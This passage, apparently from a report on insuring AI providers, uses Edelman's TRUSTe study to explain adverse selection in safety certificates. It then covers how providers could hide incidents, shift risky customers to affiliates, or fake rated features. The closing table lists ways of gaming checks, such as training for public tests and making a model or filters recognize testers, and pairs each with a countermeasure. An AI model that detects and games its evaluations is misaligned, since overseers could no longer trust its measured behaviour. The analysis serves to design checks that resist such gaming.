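Even an honest certificate can mislead if its standards are low and companies decide whether to apply, because a dubious company may gain a lot from a seal that adds little for one customers already trust. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million popular websites. He compared whether sites held either of two privacy seals with their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically checked sites for spam, spyware and scams.

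| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members looked slightly better than average, though three bad sites are too few to be sure.

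TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. This comparison addresses the possibility that members did worse because they ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated check in more ways. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly calls sites untrustworthy, and that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its program. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but SiteAdvisor's errors could explain the whole difference only if they were more common among TRUSTe's members than among similar sites.

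A voluntary AI safety certificate could attract riskier providers. A well-known bank that offers a chatbot may not need one, while an unknown company selling an image generator might use it to reassure app stores and payment firms. An insurer that gave every certificate holder a discount could then end up covering mostly riskier providers.

Stricter standards help, but they also limit how many companies get certified. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the program to new applicants. The problem arises because providers choose whether to be assessed, and requiring assessment of every provider above a certain size would remove that choice. Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable for negligence. An insurer that certifies its own customers already has some incentive to be careful, because it pays claims when it certifies the wrong ones.

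### Hiding incidents

An insurer that raises the premium after each reported incident gives providers a reason to find fewer of them. A provider can then exploit detection bias to lower its premium. Suppose a new team of investigators would cost a provider $50,000 a year, catch 100 more fraudsters and prevent $2 million of harm. If the provider bears 5% of the harm, the team saves it $100,000 and is worth hiring. If the insurer adds $1,000 to the premium for each fraudster the provider reports, the team costs $150,000 in total, and the provider is better off without it.

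Aviation reduces this problem by separating reporting from punishment. In the US, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary database for AI incidents at the US standards agency NIST, along with a legal duty to disclose severe incidents.

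Anonymous reports would help insurers learn how misuse happens, but insurers couldn't use them to set an individual provider's premium. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with so few large providers, because a detailed description of an incident may reveal which one was involved. Providers also have more to fear from lawsuits than from a regulator's fine, since a record of what they knew can make them liable. A law that kept the reports out of court would encourage providers to be open but could deprive victims of evidence.

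An insurer could instead charge only for serious incidents that someone else finds before the provider does. A provider would pay nothing extra for incidents it found and reported itself, but if it stopped looking, it would leave more for outsiders to find. The insurer would need dated records to establish who found each incident first.

### Moving risk out of view

A provider can also improve its rating without reducing misuse by moving its riskiest customers to a company that the rating doesn't cover. Suppose 5% of provider A's customers cause 80% of its expected losses of $218,960. If A transfers those customers to an affiliate with a separate policy, its own expected losses seem to fall to about $43,800. The transfer doesn't reduce the harm to victims, who may still sue A because its model was involved.

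Resellers can have the same effect without anyone intending to deceive. When another company sells access to A's model, A may record one large customer in place of 100,000 users it knows nothing about. A provider could also launch its riskiest feature as a new product under another name, so the product would have no history of claims.

The best countermeasure is probably to rate the model rather than the company. The insurer would count every token the model processes, whoever sells the access, and require affiliates and resellers to meet the same conditions. It could compare the count with the provider's revenue and computing bills, which are harder to falsify than a customer list. None of this would work for downloaded copies, whose use the provider can't measure.

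### Which features are hardest to fake

Nobody has measured what it would cost AI providers to fake each feature, so the following order, from cheapest to most expensive, is a judgment:

| Feature | How a provider could fake it | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Low number of reported incidents | Look for fewer, which saves money | Independent searches for misuse |
| Written policies and answers on a form | Write them | Audits after a claim |
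| Certificate from an assessor the provider chose | Find a lenient one | Random assignment and repeat tests |
| Score on a public test | Train for the test or publish the best of many results | Secret tests on the live product |
| Identity checks | Accept false documents or exempt some products | Test accounts in every product |
| Fast response to abuse reports | Recognize the test reports and answer those first | Test reports that look like real ones |
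| Good score on varied secret tests by an assigned assessor | Make the model or filters recognize the tester | Accounts and requests that resemble real use |
| Hosted access only | Almost impossible, since anyone can look for published weights | A search for downloadable copies |

Identity checks and fast responses rank fairly high because, when tests are well disguised, a provider has to actually do most of the checking and responding to pass them. For example, if it can't tell which reports are tests, it has to answer nearly all of them quickly.

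An insurer should generally keep the discount for a feature below the cost of faking it plus the expected penalty for getting caught. In the opening example, a misuse policy costs $5,000 to write, so the discount for having one should be at most about $5,000, even though companies that had one originally lost $80,000 less.

A feature that is hard to fake can still be a poor predictor. Grok's image editor, for example, was available only through hosted access, but users made millions of sexualized images with it.
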